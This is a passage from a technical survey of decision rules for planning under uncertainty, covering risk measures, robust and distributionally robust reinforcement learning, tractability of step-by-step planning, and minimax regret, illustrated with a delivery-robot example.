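Datasets with only four or six domains can't show whether such a method improves the tail. On five such datasets, the quantile method averaged 64.1% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training and 64.6% for the best alternative. In theory, too, α closely matches the true share of domains only when there are many of them.

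### Risk measures that change as the agent learns

Bayesian risk methods apply a percentile, a tail average or a similar measure to the posterior, so they become less cautious as data accumulate. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, use coherent risk measures, which include the tail average. Each such measure equals the worst average over some set of reweighted posteriors. Their method finds the worst weights for the current policy, adjusts the policy to do better under them, and repeats. With the tail average, it learns only from the worst share of sampled environments. Like the gradient methods for worst-case planning, it may not find the best policy.

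In Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, the agent applies a quantile at every planning step and continues to collect data as it acts. A quantile below 0.5 makes uncertain actions look worse than their average, and one above 0.5 makes them look better. For a well-explored action, the difference is roughly

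$$z_\alpha \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

before discounting, where σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value, n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and $z_\alpha$ is the matching point on the Gaussian curve. At the 0.1 quantile, $z_\alpha$ is −1.28. If σ is 10, an action tried 25 times loses 2.56 points. After 2,500 tries it loses 0.26.

A low quantile can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would reduce its caution. One test environment is a chain of states with a small reward at the start and a large one at the far end. In the six-state version, an agent with a fixed quantile of 0.1 stayed near the start, while one with 0.5 reached the far end more often. In the ten-state version, agents with quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed near the start.

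Caution helped more on a grid with a shortcut that usually led into a hole. There the 0.3 quantile generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 sometimes did worse than 0.3. Song and colleagues therefore start with a low quantile and raise it over time, especially for actions the agent has rarely tried. On the chain and the grid, their method accumulated smaller losses than a standard method that plans for one environment drawn at random from the posterior.

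The quantile used at each step differs from the quantile of the whole return. To guarantee a return with 90% probability in a problem with ten states, the proof uses a quantile of about 0.01 at each state, which adds to the conservatism. An agent that uses an upper quantile has no such guarantee, because it deliberately tests actions that may turn out badly.

### Who sets the share, and over what distribution

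Campi and Calafiore note that the probabilities in a chance constraint may be real frequencies or may only express how much importance the designer gives to each case. The mathematics is the same, but a 1% limit is a prediction about failures only if the probabilities are frequencies. For example, a simulator that draws friction uniformly between two values gives no information about how many real floors are slippery, so a robot that passes in 99% of simulated buildings could fail in 10% of real ones.

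The designer also has to decide whether to limit the share of buildings where a robot fails or the share of people affected. If every building is equally likely to be drawn, a small office counts as much as a large hospital, and the 1% of buildings where the robot fails could contain 20% of the people it meets. Drawing buildings in proportion to their number of occupants would limit the share of people affected. Under either choice, all the failures could still fall on one group, such as people in older buildings with steep ramps.

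The number of deployments matters too. A company with one robot may find a 2% chance of site C acceptable. A company that sends 500 robots to independently drawn sites should expect about ten to be at sites like C. If it uses Fast everywhere because the 90% rule permits it, each of those ten or so robots earns −400 on average and causes harm in 40% of its runs.

No theorem determines the right share. In the delivery example, a company that keeps the profits from fast deliveries has reason to choose 10%, while the people who work at C would want a share below 2%, so that the rule could not leave their site out. The parties may also disagree about the probabilities. If a regulator considers some buildings up to three times as likely as the company does, a policy that fails in 1% of environments by the company's estimate could fail in 3% by the regulator's. Campi and Calafiore suggest drawing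 a separate sample from each party's distribution and requiring the decision to meet the standard in all the samples. Each party then has a guarantee under its own probabilities, but the decision may be more cautious than any one of them would have required.

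## Which rules can be solved one step at a time

When there are too many policies to compare one by one, designers need a faster algorithm to find the best one. Researchers have efficient algorithms for only some rules, and this has influenced which rules they use.

Most of the efficient algorithms use dynamic programming, which calculates a state's value from the values of the states that may follow it. Benyamine and colleagues worked out which rules allow this. They treat the transition probabilities as random, which makes each policy's expected return random too, and score the policy by applying a risk measure ρ to that expected return. The worst case, the average and the percentile are different choices of ρ.

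### What an update has to get right

For a fixed policy π, the step-by-step equation is

$$v(s) = \rho\Big(\sum_{a}\pi(a \mid s)\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]\Big)$$

Here P is random, and v(s) is the score of the policy's whole return from state s. The right side applies ρ to a single step and uses the scores of the next states for all later steps. A similar equation for the best policy adds a maximum over policies.

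If both equations hold, some memoryless policy is best from every starting state, and repeated updates will find it, as they do for the worst case.

Benyamine and colleagues show how the equation can fail with an example that has two states and no choices. A machine earns 1 in each step that it starts in the running state. It then keeps running with probability X or stops for good. X is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is ½. If X stays the same throughout, the expected return is 1/(1 − X/2), and its average over X is

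$$\int_0^1 \frac{dx}{1 - x/2} = 2\ln 2 \approx 1.386$$

One update should leave this value unchanged, but it gives 1 + ½ × ½ × 1.386, or about 1.347. The update multiplies the average chance of continuing (½) by the average value of continuing (1.386). When X is high, the machine is both more likely to continue and worth more if it does, so multiplying the two averages gives too low a result.

The worst case passes the same test. The machine is worth 1 at X = 0, and an update using X = 0 gives 1 again. The best case, at X = 1, is worth 2 before and after the update.

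### Drawn once or redrawn at every step

The average fails here because X is static, meaning it is drawn at random once and then stays fixed. Benyamine and colleagues also consider resampled environments, where new transition probabilities are drawn at every step, independently of earlier draws. The machine then continues with overall probability ½ at each step, whatever happened before. The update leaves its value, 4/3, unchanged.

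Grand-Clément proves that when the environment is redrawn, a policy's average return depends only on the average transition probabilities. A designer can therefore average the candidates' transition probabilities and solve one ordinary Markov decision process. Averaging gave the wrong answer in the earlier two-ramp example because the robot stayed in one building. It would have given the right answer if each ramp had been in a newly drawn building.

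Redrawing also simplifies the rule with several priors. If the designer can choose the prior for each state separately, and the resulting set of average transition probabilities is convex and closed, the rule becomes a worst-case problem over those averages, which the usual robust algorithms can solve.

Redrawing the unknown environment at each step suits conditions that change from step to step, such as gusts of wind. Treating a fixed unknown this way can hide a serious risk. Suppose a robot's brakes don't work at 2% of sites. A robot that stays at one site has a 2% chance of ten days without working brakes. If the calculation redraws the site every day, the chance of ten such days in a row is about one in 10¹⁷.

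Benyamine and colleagues show that the same memoryless policy can be optimal for the worst case whether the environment is static or resampled.

### The rules that pass

The main theorem covers risk measures that are law-invariant and monotone. A risk measure is law-invariant if the score it gives a policy depends only on the possible returns and their probabilities, not on which environment produces which return. It is monotone if a policy that does at least as well as another in every environment never gets a lower score. The average, the worst case, percentiles and tail averages all have both properties. Regret is not law-invariant in this sense, because it compares each return with the best possible return in the same environment.

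Benyamine and colleagues prove that, among these risk measures, the step-by-step equations hold only for the following:

| Environment | Risk measures that satisfy the equations |
|---|---|
| Static | Worst case, best case |
| Resampled | Worst case, best case, average |

Percentiles and tail averages don't satisfy them in either setting. The equation for evaluating a fixed policy holds for exactly the same measures as the equation for finding the best policy.

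A measure counts as satisfying the equations only if they hold in every problem where the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others and the set of possible transition probabilities has no gaps. Without these restrictions, even the worst case would fail. A percentile can still satisfy them in a particular problem, as it does in the machine example. Benyamine and colleagues also let the update and the objective use different risk measures, but this added no new rules.

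### Why percentiles and tail averages fail

The proof uses a small problem in which the agent goes left with probability Z and right otherwise. The expected return is X on the left and Y on the right, and all three quantities are uncertain and independent. For the step-by-step equation to hold, the risk measure must satisfy

$$\rho\big(\gamma\,[ZX + (1-Z)Y]\big) = \rho\big(\gamma\,[Z\rho(X) + (1-Z)\rho(Y)]\big)$$

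The left side is the score of the whole return, and the right side combines the separate scores of the two branches. If Z is 1, the equation implies that halving every return halves the score. If Z is ½, it implies that the score of a sum of independent quantities equals the sum of their scores.

Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to one of two wings of a building. Its expected return in each wing is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, independently of the other wing. Leaving out discounting, the scores are:

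| Risk measure | Scoring each wing, then averaging | Scoring the whole return |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | 0 |
| Best case | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |
| 10th percentile | 10 | 22.4 |
| Tail average, worst 10% | 5 | 14.9 |

The calculation by wing gives a 10th percentile of 10 because it assumes a poor result in both wings at once. The chance that both returns are 10 or less is only 1%.

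Benyamine and colleagues rule out everything else with a 2024 theorem by Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz. The theorem implies that any monotone, law-invariant measure that adds over independent quantities and assigns every constant its own value is a weighted mixture of entropic risk measures. Entropic risk measures range from the worst case through the average to the best case. For a normal distribution, an entropic measure equals the mean plus or minus a multiple of the variance. Doubling every return doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the scaling condition excludes every entropic measure except the average and the two extremes.

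The remaining candidates are mixtures of those three, such as the midpoint between the worst and best cases. They fail because the equation also requires the score of a product of independent, non-negative quantities to equal the product of their scores. Under the midpoint rule, two such quantities that range from 1 to 3 each score 2, so their product should score 4. But the product ranges from 1 to 9, so it scores 5. The average meets this requirement, but the machine example rules it out for static environments.

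A second theorem replaces monotonicity with a form of continuity, under which small changes in the distribution of returns change the score only slightly. Because the measure must scale and add, a quantity has the same score as the average of many independent copies of it. That average approaches the mean as the number of copies grows, so by continuity the score must equal the mean. The mean is then the only measure that works for resampled environments, and no measure works for static ones. The worst case isn't continuous, since a disastrous environment with a tiny probability can change it completely.

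### Tractable and hard cases

A rule that fails the equations might still have an efficient algorithm of another kind. Benyamine and colleagues therefore also list what researchers have proved about the difficulty of finding the best policy:

| Rule | Static | Resampled |
|---|---|---|
| One known environment | Tractable | Tractable |
| Worst case | Tractable | Tractable |
| Best case | Tractable | Tractable |
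| Average | NP-hard | Tractable |
| Percentile | NP-hard | NP-hard |

"Tractable" means that, for a fixed discount factor, computing time grows only polynomially with problem size. The entries for the worst and best cases assume a convex, rectangular set, in which the opponent can choose the probabilities in each state independently. The average over static environments is NP-hard even with two equally likely environments. The table omits tail averages, whose status Benyamine and colleagues describe as unknown.

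### Adding information to the state

One way around the theorem is to let the value depend on more than the current state. Bayes-adaptive planning does this for the average by making the value depend on the agent's beliefs as well, which makes the problem much larger.

Researchers have used the same approach for tail averages over luck in a single known environment. If X is the total reward of a run, its tail average over the worst share δ is

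$$\text{CVaR}_\delta(X) = \max_{\xi}\ \Big\{\xi - \frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\xi - X,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

For a fixed threshold ξ, the agent only has to minimize the average amount by which its total reward falls below ξ. It can do this one step at a time if the state includes the reward collected so far. With 100 original states and whole-number reward totals from 0 to 1,000, the planner has to handle about 100,000 combinations of state and total, and it must also search over thresholds.

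A popular alternative adds the share δ to the state. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that for tail averages this method can return a policy that isn't the best, contrary to earlier claims. A similar method does work for percentiles.

These methods don't directly apply when the environment is unknown. The reward from one run depends partly on chance, so it doesn't give the policy's expected return in that environment. Benyamine and colleagues leave open whether adding something else to the state would work.

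For worst-case planning, adding information to the state can remove some of the excess caution that comes from treating states independently. Grand-Clément describes a model called "lightning does not strike twice", in which the opponent can depart from the expected transition probabilities only a limited number of times, and the state includes the number of departures so far. In the earlier example of a route with ten places to cross, an opponent who could make every place bad reduced the success rate to 0.1%. Limiting the opponent to one bad place raises it to 19%, and the planner needs only two copies of each state.

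But the agent has to know when the opponent has used a departure, and a robot that crosses a ramp often can't tell whether the ramp was bad. Some other sets need so many copies of each state that the method becomes impractical.

### Applying the risk measure at every step

Nested risk measures restore dynamic programming by scoring the last step first, then using each result to score the step before it. The planning method of Lobo and colleagues works this way, taking a percentile at each step.

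The nested score can differ greatly from the score of the whole return. Suppose an agent earns 0 or 10 on each of two coin tosses, and the designer scores results by the average over the worst half. The total is 0 with probability ¼, 10 with probability ½ and 20 with probability ¼, so the worst half averages 5. The nested calculation scores the second toss at 0 and then the first at 0, for a total of 0. If the agent learned both results at the same time, the nested score would be 5, although the possible totals and their probabilities would be the same.

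The extra caution grows with the number of steps. A tail average over the worst 10% of whole runs can multiply the probability of any run by at most ten. A nested version can multiply it by up to ten at each step, or 1,000 over three steps. Grand-Clément shows that nesting a tail average, or any other coherent risk measure, amounts to solving a rectangular worst-case problem. Nesting therefore gives the designer an efficient algorithm, but it solves a form of the worst-case rule.

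### Improving the policy directly

A designer can also keep the original objective and improve the policy through small changes, if they can estimate how each change affects the score. This works with percentiles and tail averages and doesn't need the step-by-step equations. The search may stop at a policy that no small change improves, as in the counterexample by Kitamura and colleagues. The search also usually covers only policies without memory, and Benyamine and colleagues point out that the best policy may need memory.

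### Tractability and the choice of rule

Benyamine and colleagues say their theorem explains why nobody has found another rule compatible with dynamic programming since the robust methods of 2005, despite much interest in percentiles and tail averages. The wide use of the worst case is therefore partly evidence that it is easier to compute, and doesn't show that designers consider it the right attitude to risk or that they should.

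This reason for using the worst case also does not apply to small problems. If a company has only a few approved policies and can estimate their returns at each site, it can apply any of the rules with a spreadsheet.

The best case satisfies the same equations as the worst case and is just as tractable. In the delivery example, it selects Fast, which returns 100 at site A but causes harm in 40% of runs at site C.

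## What conservatism costs and how it can be reduced

The worst-case rule is easier to compute than most of the alternatives, but in the delivery example it leaves the robot parked. This conservatism lowers the return in likely environments. At site A, which has a probability of 90%, Halt earns 50 points less than Fast, and Careful earns 20 less. Averaged over the three sites, the shortfalls are 36.8 points for Halt and 8.4 for Careful.

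The company has to weigh these losses against the harm they prevent. Over 1,000 runs, distributed across the sites according to their probabilities, it should expect 9.7 injuries with Fast, 0.9 with Careful and none with Halt. Switching from Fast to Careful loses 8,400 points and prevents 8.8 injuries, so the company gives up about 960 points per injury prevented. Switching from Careful to Halt loses another 28,400 points and prevents only 0.9 injuries, or about 31,000 points per injury. A company could reasonably choose Careful over both Fast and Halt.

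### A budget for how much can go wrong

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim studied this trade-off for linear optimisation in "The Price of Robustness" (2004). An earlier method, published by Allen Soyster in 1973, protected a decision against every uncertain number taking its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim let the designer set a budget, Γ, for how many of the numbers may do so. One of their examples is a packing problem with 200 items, each with a value and an estimated weight that could be wrong by up to 10%. The goal is to pack the most value without exceeding a capacity of 4,000. For a whole number Γ, the constraint is

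$$\sum_j a_j x_j + \max_{|S| \le \Gamma}\ \sum_{j \in S} \hat a_j\, |x_j| \ \le\ b$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if item j is packed and 0 if it is not, $a_j$ is its estimated weight, $\hat a_j$ is the largest possible error in that estimate and b is the capacity. The maximum adds the Γ errors that would increase the load most. Setting Γ to 0 ignores the errors, and setting it to the number of uncertain weights, n, gives Soyster's method.

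The packing is certain to fit if at most Γ weights are wrong. If more are wrong, it may still fit, because some items will be lighter than expected. Bertsimas and Sim prove that the probability of exceeding the capacity is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\Gamma^2}{2n}\right)$$

provided the errors are independent, stay within their ranges and are distributed symmetrically around zero. The proof scales each error to lie between −1 and 1 and bounds the probability that a weighted sum of them reaches Γ. For any positive θ, that probability is at most $e^{-\theta\Gamma}$ times the average of e raised to θ times the sum. Independence splits this average into n factors, and symmetry keeps each factor below $e^{\theta^2/2}$. Choosing θ = Γ/n gives the bound.

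For a 1% limit, the formula requires a Γ of about 3√n. That is 43 of 200 weights, or 303 of 10,000. With nine or fewer weights it offers no saving, because the designer has to protect against all of them. Bertsimas and Sim also derive a sharper bound, which they use in the packing example:

| Γ | Simple bound on overload | Sharper bound | Value packed | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 5,592 | 0 |
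| 14.1 | 61% | 18% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 25.5 | 20% | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 3.4% | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

A designer who accepts a 0.57% chance of overload therefore pays less than a third of the price of full protection.

The saving depends on the errors being independent. At Γ = 36.8, the packing reserves at most about 107 units of capacity for errors. If a faulty scale had made every estimate 10% too low, the load would be nearly 390 units heavier than expected. The errors in the delivery example are also shared, since a wet building affects every ramp in it. A designer can still use a budget there, but the exponential bound would not apply.

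### Robust and ordinary policies in simulated control

Robust training does not always reduce performance in the original environment. In "Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (2017), Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained simulated robots while an adversary pushed them. In tests without pushes, their best one-legged hopper scored 3,590, while the best one trained without the adversary scored 3,614. Their best two-legged walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 without adversarial training.

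The advantage of a robust policy usually depends on how far the environment changes. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) compares robust policies with an ordinary one on a simulated problem with five states and three steps. The ordinary policy's performance fell sharply as the environment changed, and every robust policy did better once the change exceeded 0.6 on the paper's scale. Below 0.6, some robust policies did no better, so a designer who expects only small changes may gain nothing from robustness.

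In the largest recent comparison, robust algorithms outperformed standard ones even under mild disturbances. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 robust and six standard algorithms on locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks, with 220 kinds and degrees of disturbance. On a scale normalised for each task, the robust algorithms led by 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels and by 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups did worse as the disturbances grew.

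Part of that lead comes from the underlying learning algorithms, not from the robust methods added to them. One family of methods learns from recorded data using a generative model of the environment. It beat the standard algorithms by 9.8 points on average, but beat its own base algorithm by only 2.5, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Methods that disturbed the training environment beat their base algorithms by 6.6 points, and online methods that changed the learning procedure beat theirs by 5.5. Two of the three methods in the last group also trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for their base algorithm.

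These scores measure how much robustness helps under disturbance, but not how much it lowers performance when there is no disturbance. They also fall well short of a guarantee, since the strongest robust algorithms fell below half of their undisturbed scores when Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances.

Exact calculations on small models show how much worst-case performance a plan can lose when it is made for a single reference environment. In three models in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026), such plans had worst-case average rewards of −2, −1 and 0.1, while the best robust plans had 0, −0.075 and 0.4.

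### Training for the worst group

In supervised learning, researchers apply the worst-case rule to groups of examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average error in whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and g for a group. In practice the algorithm trains on all groups but gives more weight to those with higher past errors.

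Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested the method in "Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" (2020). In one task, a model had to tell whether the person in a photograph had blond hair. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training photographs, so a model could score well on average by relying on the association between blond hair and women.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
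|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 93.5% | 86.7% |

Group DRO alone made no difference, because a large network can memorise the few blond men in its training data. The training error is then close to zero in every group, so the worst-case rule has nothing to correct. The penalty makes memorising harder. With it, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 48.9 points.

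Later tests on new domains were less favourable. "In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" (Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared ordinary training with many alternatives, including group DRO, on seven collections of datasets. When every method was tuned with equal care, none beat ordinary training by more than one point of average accuracy. Eastwood and colleagues found similarly small differences on five of these collections. These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who tested on groups that also appeared in training, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested on domains that did not. For example, planning for the worst hospital in the training data may not help at a hospital with a new kind of scanner.

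Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example and enough examples of each group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested correction methods on image datasets with 800 training examples, including only eight from each rare group. With two validation examples per rare group, measured accuracy there could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse for choosing settings. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO. The most consistent of these generated altered images to fill out the rare groups, but it relied on an unbiased teacher to label them. The study applied group DRO to models that had already learned the wrong feature, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

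The choice of groups also affects how much performance is lost to conservatism. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups a language model's training problems by difficulty. If some group contains problems that no model could solve, its error stays highest whatever the model learns, and a strict worst-group rule stops rewarding progress on the other groups.

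### Smaller uncertainty sets

Designers can reduce conservatism without changing the rule by removing environments that the evidence does not support. Treating each transition as a separate unknown is one source of excess conservatism. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) instead estimates the parameters that several transitions share. Its uncertainty sets and performance guarantees were much tighter than those from a separate interval for each transition, in several cases by orders of magnitude. The tightest sets took the most computation, but a slightly looser kind took less.

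Suppose a robot has crossed each of 25 ramps 100 times. If each ramp has its own failure rate, the earlier formula gives a margin of error of 19 percentage points per ramp, at 95% confidence overall. If all the ramps share one rate, pooling the 2,500 crossings reduces the margin to 2.7 points. But pooling keeps the guarantee only if the ramps do have the same failure rate, since the narrower range would exclude the failure rate of a single wet ramp among dry ones.

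Another remedy is a limit on the total error across all states, which applies the idea behind Γ to sequential decisions. The resulting uncertainty set is not rectangular, so the usual step-by-step methods do not apply. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that the general hardness result doesn't cover sets defined by a single small limit. The designer still has to justify the limit, because the guarantee fails if the total error is larger.

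*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) keeps the full collection of environments but adjusts how often the agent trains in each. An environment's weight grows exponentially as the current policy's return there falls, and a temperature controls how quickly. At a temperature of 100 in the delivery example, site C's share of training would rise from 2% to 74% for Fast but only to 2.9% for Careful, so training concentrates on C only while the policy does badly there. At a temperature of 1,000, C's share for Fast would be 3.2%. The method outperformed earlier robust methods in the paper's tests, but a reweighted average does not guarantee a minimum return.

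### Letting safe data shrink the set

The company can also shrink the set after deployment begins. Suppose an attendant tests the robot's brakes ten times on a wet ramp at walking pace, and the chance of a skid is 10% at site A, 20% at B and 60% at C. The company decides to drop C from the set if the robot skids at most twice. It would drop C correctly 93% of the time at A, and wrongly 1.2% of the time at C. Without C, the worst-case rule selects Careful, which raises the return at A from 50 to 80. Selecting Fast would also require ruling out B, which would take many more tests because B's skid rate is closer to A's.

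This approach keeps the worst-case rule but accepts a small chance of discarding the true environment. The company also has to pay for tests that are both safe and informative, which it cannot get by leaving the robot parked.

### Choosing among policies with the same worst case

Several policies may share the best worst-case return but perform differently in other environments. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) propose choosing one of these that is also best-effort, meaning that no other policy strictly dominates it. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every candidate environment and better in at least one.

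In one example, an agent starts in a state that gives no reward and tries to reach one that gives a reward of 1 per step. The first action succeeds with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0, so both actions have zero value and the worst-case rule does not distinguish between them. At ξ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, always using the second action returns 6.2 and always using the first returns 4.5. The second action is better for every ξ above zero, so only the policy that always uses it is best-effort.

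Abate and colleagues prove that a policy with both properties exists whenever the uncertainty in each state is independent of that in the others. Their algorithm first finds all policies with the best worst-case return, then keeps those that do best in the most favourable environment. It breaks any remaining ties by comparing how quickly the return changes as the probabilities move away from these two extremes.

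They tested the method on grids where the agent could choose between a fixed chance of slipping and one that might be lower. PRISM, a widely used tool for analysing such problems, tended to keep the first worst-case optimum it found. On a 100-state grid, PRISM chose the better action in 90% of states when that action came first in the program, and in 22% when it came second. The new method chose the better action in every state. On grids with 10,000 states, it added about 11% to the running time.

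The method doesn't lower the worst-case return, but it helps only when policies tie exactly for the best one. In the delivery example, Halt is the only policy with a worst-case return of 50, so the method still selects it. If the company would accept a worst case ten points lower, it could choose Careful and gain 28.4 points on average. Abate and colleagues leave extending the method to near-ties for future work.

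*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* mentions an older approach that blends performance in a reference environment with worst-case performance. With site A as the reference, Careful has the best blended score whenever A's weight is between 25% and about 96%, so the company can be very unsure of the right weight and still reach the same decision. The weight is not a probability, and a blended score of 60 does not guarantee a return of 60 at any site.

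### Separate rules for reward and harm

Designers can also judge harm by its worst case and reward by its average. Under the example's 2% harm limit, this selects Careful instead of Halt. The loss of average return falls from 36.8 points to 8.4, but the guaranteed return also falls, from 50 to 40.

A low harm limit can bring back the full loss of return from conservatism. Careful causes harm in 1.5% of runs at C, so halving the limit to 1% would exclude it and leave only Halt. The average return given up would more than quadruple. A company should therefore calculate this loss at several limits before it chooses one.

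Mankowitz and colleagues tested a mixed design of this kind with one of their two learning algorithms. In unfamiliar versions of the tasks, it had an average return of 723 and exceeded the cost limit by 0.12 on average, compared with 734 and 0.10 for the version that applied the worst case to both return and cost. The returns varied by about 80 points either way, so the experiment does not show which design has the higher return. The mixed design tended to do worse when the changes to the tasks were large.

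Results from a drawer-opening task tested by Chen and colleagues suggest that a cautious cost limit need not reduce performance. One algorithm trained on varied simulators without a cost limit. Another had a limit and an extra penalty wherever its models' predictions of what would happen next differed. Both reached about 99.6% on the performance measure, but the first never stayed within the cost budget, while the second did so in 84% of episodes. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the limit from that of the penalty.

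### When caution causes harm

So far the example has assumed that a parked robot is harmless. Critics of conservative design argue that an over-cautious system can be unsafe, because doing nothing may hurt people or because users may switch it off or replace it with something riskier. For example, a hospital that withholds a treatment until it has ruled out every bad outcome may harm the patients who needed it.

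Concern about false alarms can lead engineers to weaken a safety function. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Uber's engineers worried that their self-driving test car would brake hard for hazards that did not exist, so they made the software wait one second after detecting an emergency before it could brake hard. The car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The board's report gave the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, so the case does not show that the delay caused the death.

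Defenders of the worst-case rule can reply that these are consequences of a policy and belong in the calculation. Suppose that staff who are tired of a parked robot sometimes override Halt and run Fast instead. If they did this on more than 9.4% of runs, Halt would cause more harm on average than Careful. At site C, the threshold would be 3.8%. At an override rate of 2.2%, Halt's worst-case return would also fall below Careful's, so the worst-case rule would itself reject Halt.

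The same applies to harm from inaction. If the couriers who replace the robot are injured in 0.2% of runs, Halt causes more harm on average than Careful, whose average rate is 0.091%. Halt would still be safer at C, where Careful's rate is 1.5%. Counting courier injuries therefore changes the choice if we average harm across environments, but not if we judge strictly by the worst case.

A company that wants faster deliveries has an incentive to overestimate how often people will override a cautious policy. It could instead measure the override rate in a trial, or prevent overrides with a lock. The company can also restart a parked robot later but can't undo an injury, which is an advantage of stopping that these numbers don't include. That advantage is smaller when delay can do permanent damage, as with an untreated patient.

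## Minimising the largest regret

In the delivery example, the worst-case rule selects Halt, but the minimax regret rule selects Careful, which falls at most 20 points short of the best return at every site. Savage introduced the minimax regret rule in "The Theory of Statistical Decision" (1951). Manski (2020), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls the policy this rule selects "uniformly nearest to optimal".

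### A site where every policy does badly

Suppose the company learns of a fourth possible site, D, where the client will cancel the contract and charge a penalty whatever the robot does, so every policy earns −500 there.

| Return | A | B | C | D | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 60 | −400 | −500 | −500 | 450 |
| Careful | 80 | 70 | 40 | −500 | −500 | 20 |
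| Halt | 50 | 50 | 50 | −500 | −500 | 50 |

All the policies now have the same lowest return, so the worst-case rule ranks them equally. No policy could have done better at D, so every regret there is zero and the minimax regret rule still selects Careful.

A tiny difference at D would break the tie, but not sensibly. If Fast earned −499 there, the worst-case rule would select Fast for the sake of one point, despite its −400 at C. Minimax regret would still select Careful, because any cost that is the same for every option in a scenario cancels out. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this cancellation as a main reason why planners prefer regret. For example, someone planning power stations doesn't need to know what a national hydrogen network would cost if the country would pay for it whichever stations they build.

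However, minimax regret doesn't guarantee a minimum return. *A Minimax-Bayes Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* recommends the worst-case rule when results must not fall below some threshold, as in surgery. If only the original three sites are possible and a return below 45 would bankrupt the company, the company should choose Halt, even though Careful's largest regret is smaller.

### An adversary that searches for regret

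A simulator can produce far too many levels to list in a table. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, therefore train the agent against a program that searches for levels where its regret is high. Their method, PAIRED, has three learners. The protagonist is the agent that the designers want to use, and the antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same levels. The adversary builds the levels, for example by placing the walls and the goal of a maze. Each round has four steps:

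1. The adversary proposes a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The protagonist adjusts its policy to lower this estimate, while the antagonist and the adversary adjust theirs to raise it.

An adversary trained only to lower the protagonist's return tends to wall off the goal, so the protagonist learns nothing. Under PAIRED, the adversary gains nothing from an impossible level, because the antagonist fails too, and gains most from levels that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist can't. If quick solutions earn more, the antagonist scores highest on the easiest of these levels, so the adversary starts there and moves to harder ones as the protagonist improves.

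Training may never reach an equilibrium, where the protagonist can't do better by changing its policy and the antagonist and adversary can't do better by changing theirs together. If it does, the antagonist must be earning the best possible return on the proposed level, so the estimate equals the true regret, and the adversary must have found the level where that regret is largest. The game is zero-sum, so the minimax theorem implies that no other policy has a smaller maximum regret than the protagonist's.

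Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every solvable level, provided that such a policy exists and that successes earn much more than failures. Suppose successes earn 8 to 10 and failures earn 0 to 2. Failing a solvable level then gives a regret of at least 6, while succeeding gives at most 2. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level therefore has a lower maximum regret than any policy that fails one.

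On the two hardest hand-designed test mazes, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained against a worst-case adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels never succeeded. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies regret-based training to proxy goals.

### When the best return is unknown

Designers need the best possible return on each level to calculate regret exactly, but they rarely know it. They could train a separate agent to solve each level, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is resource-intensive when learning takes many attempts.

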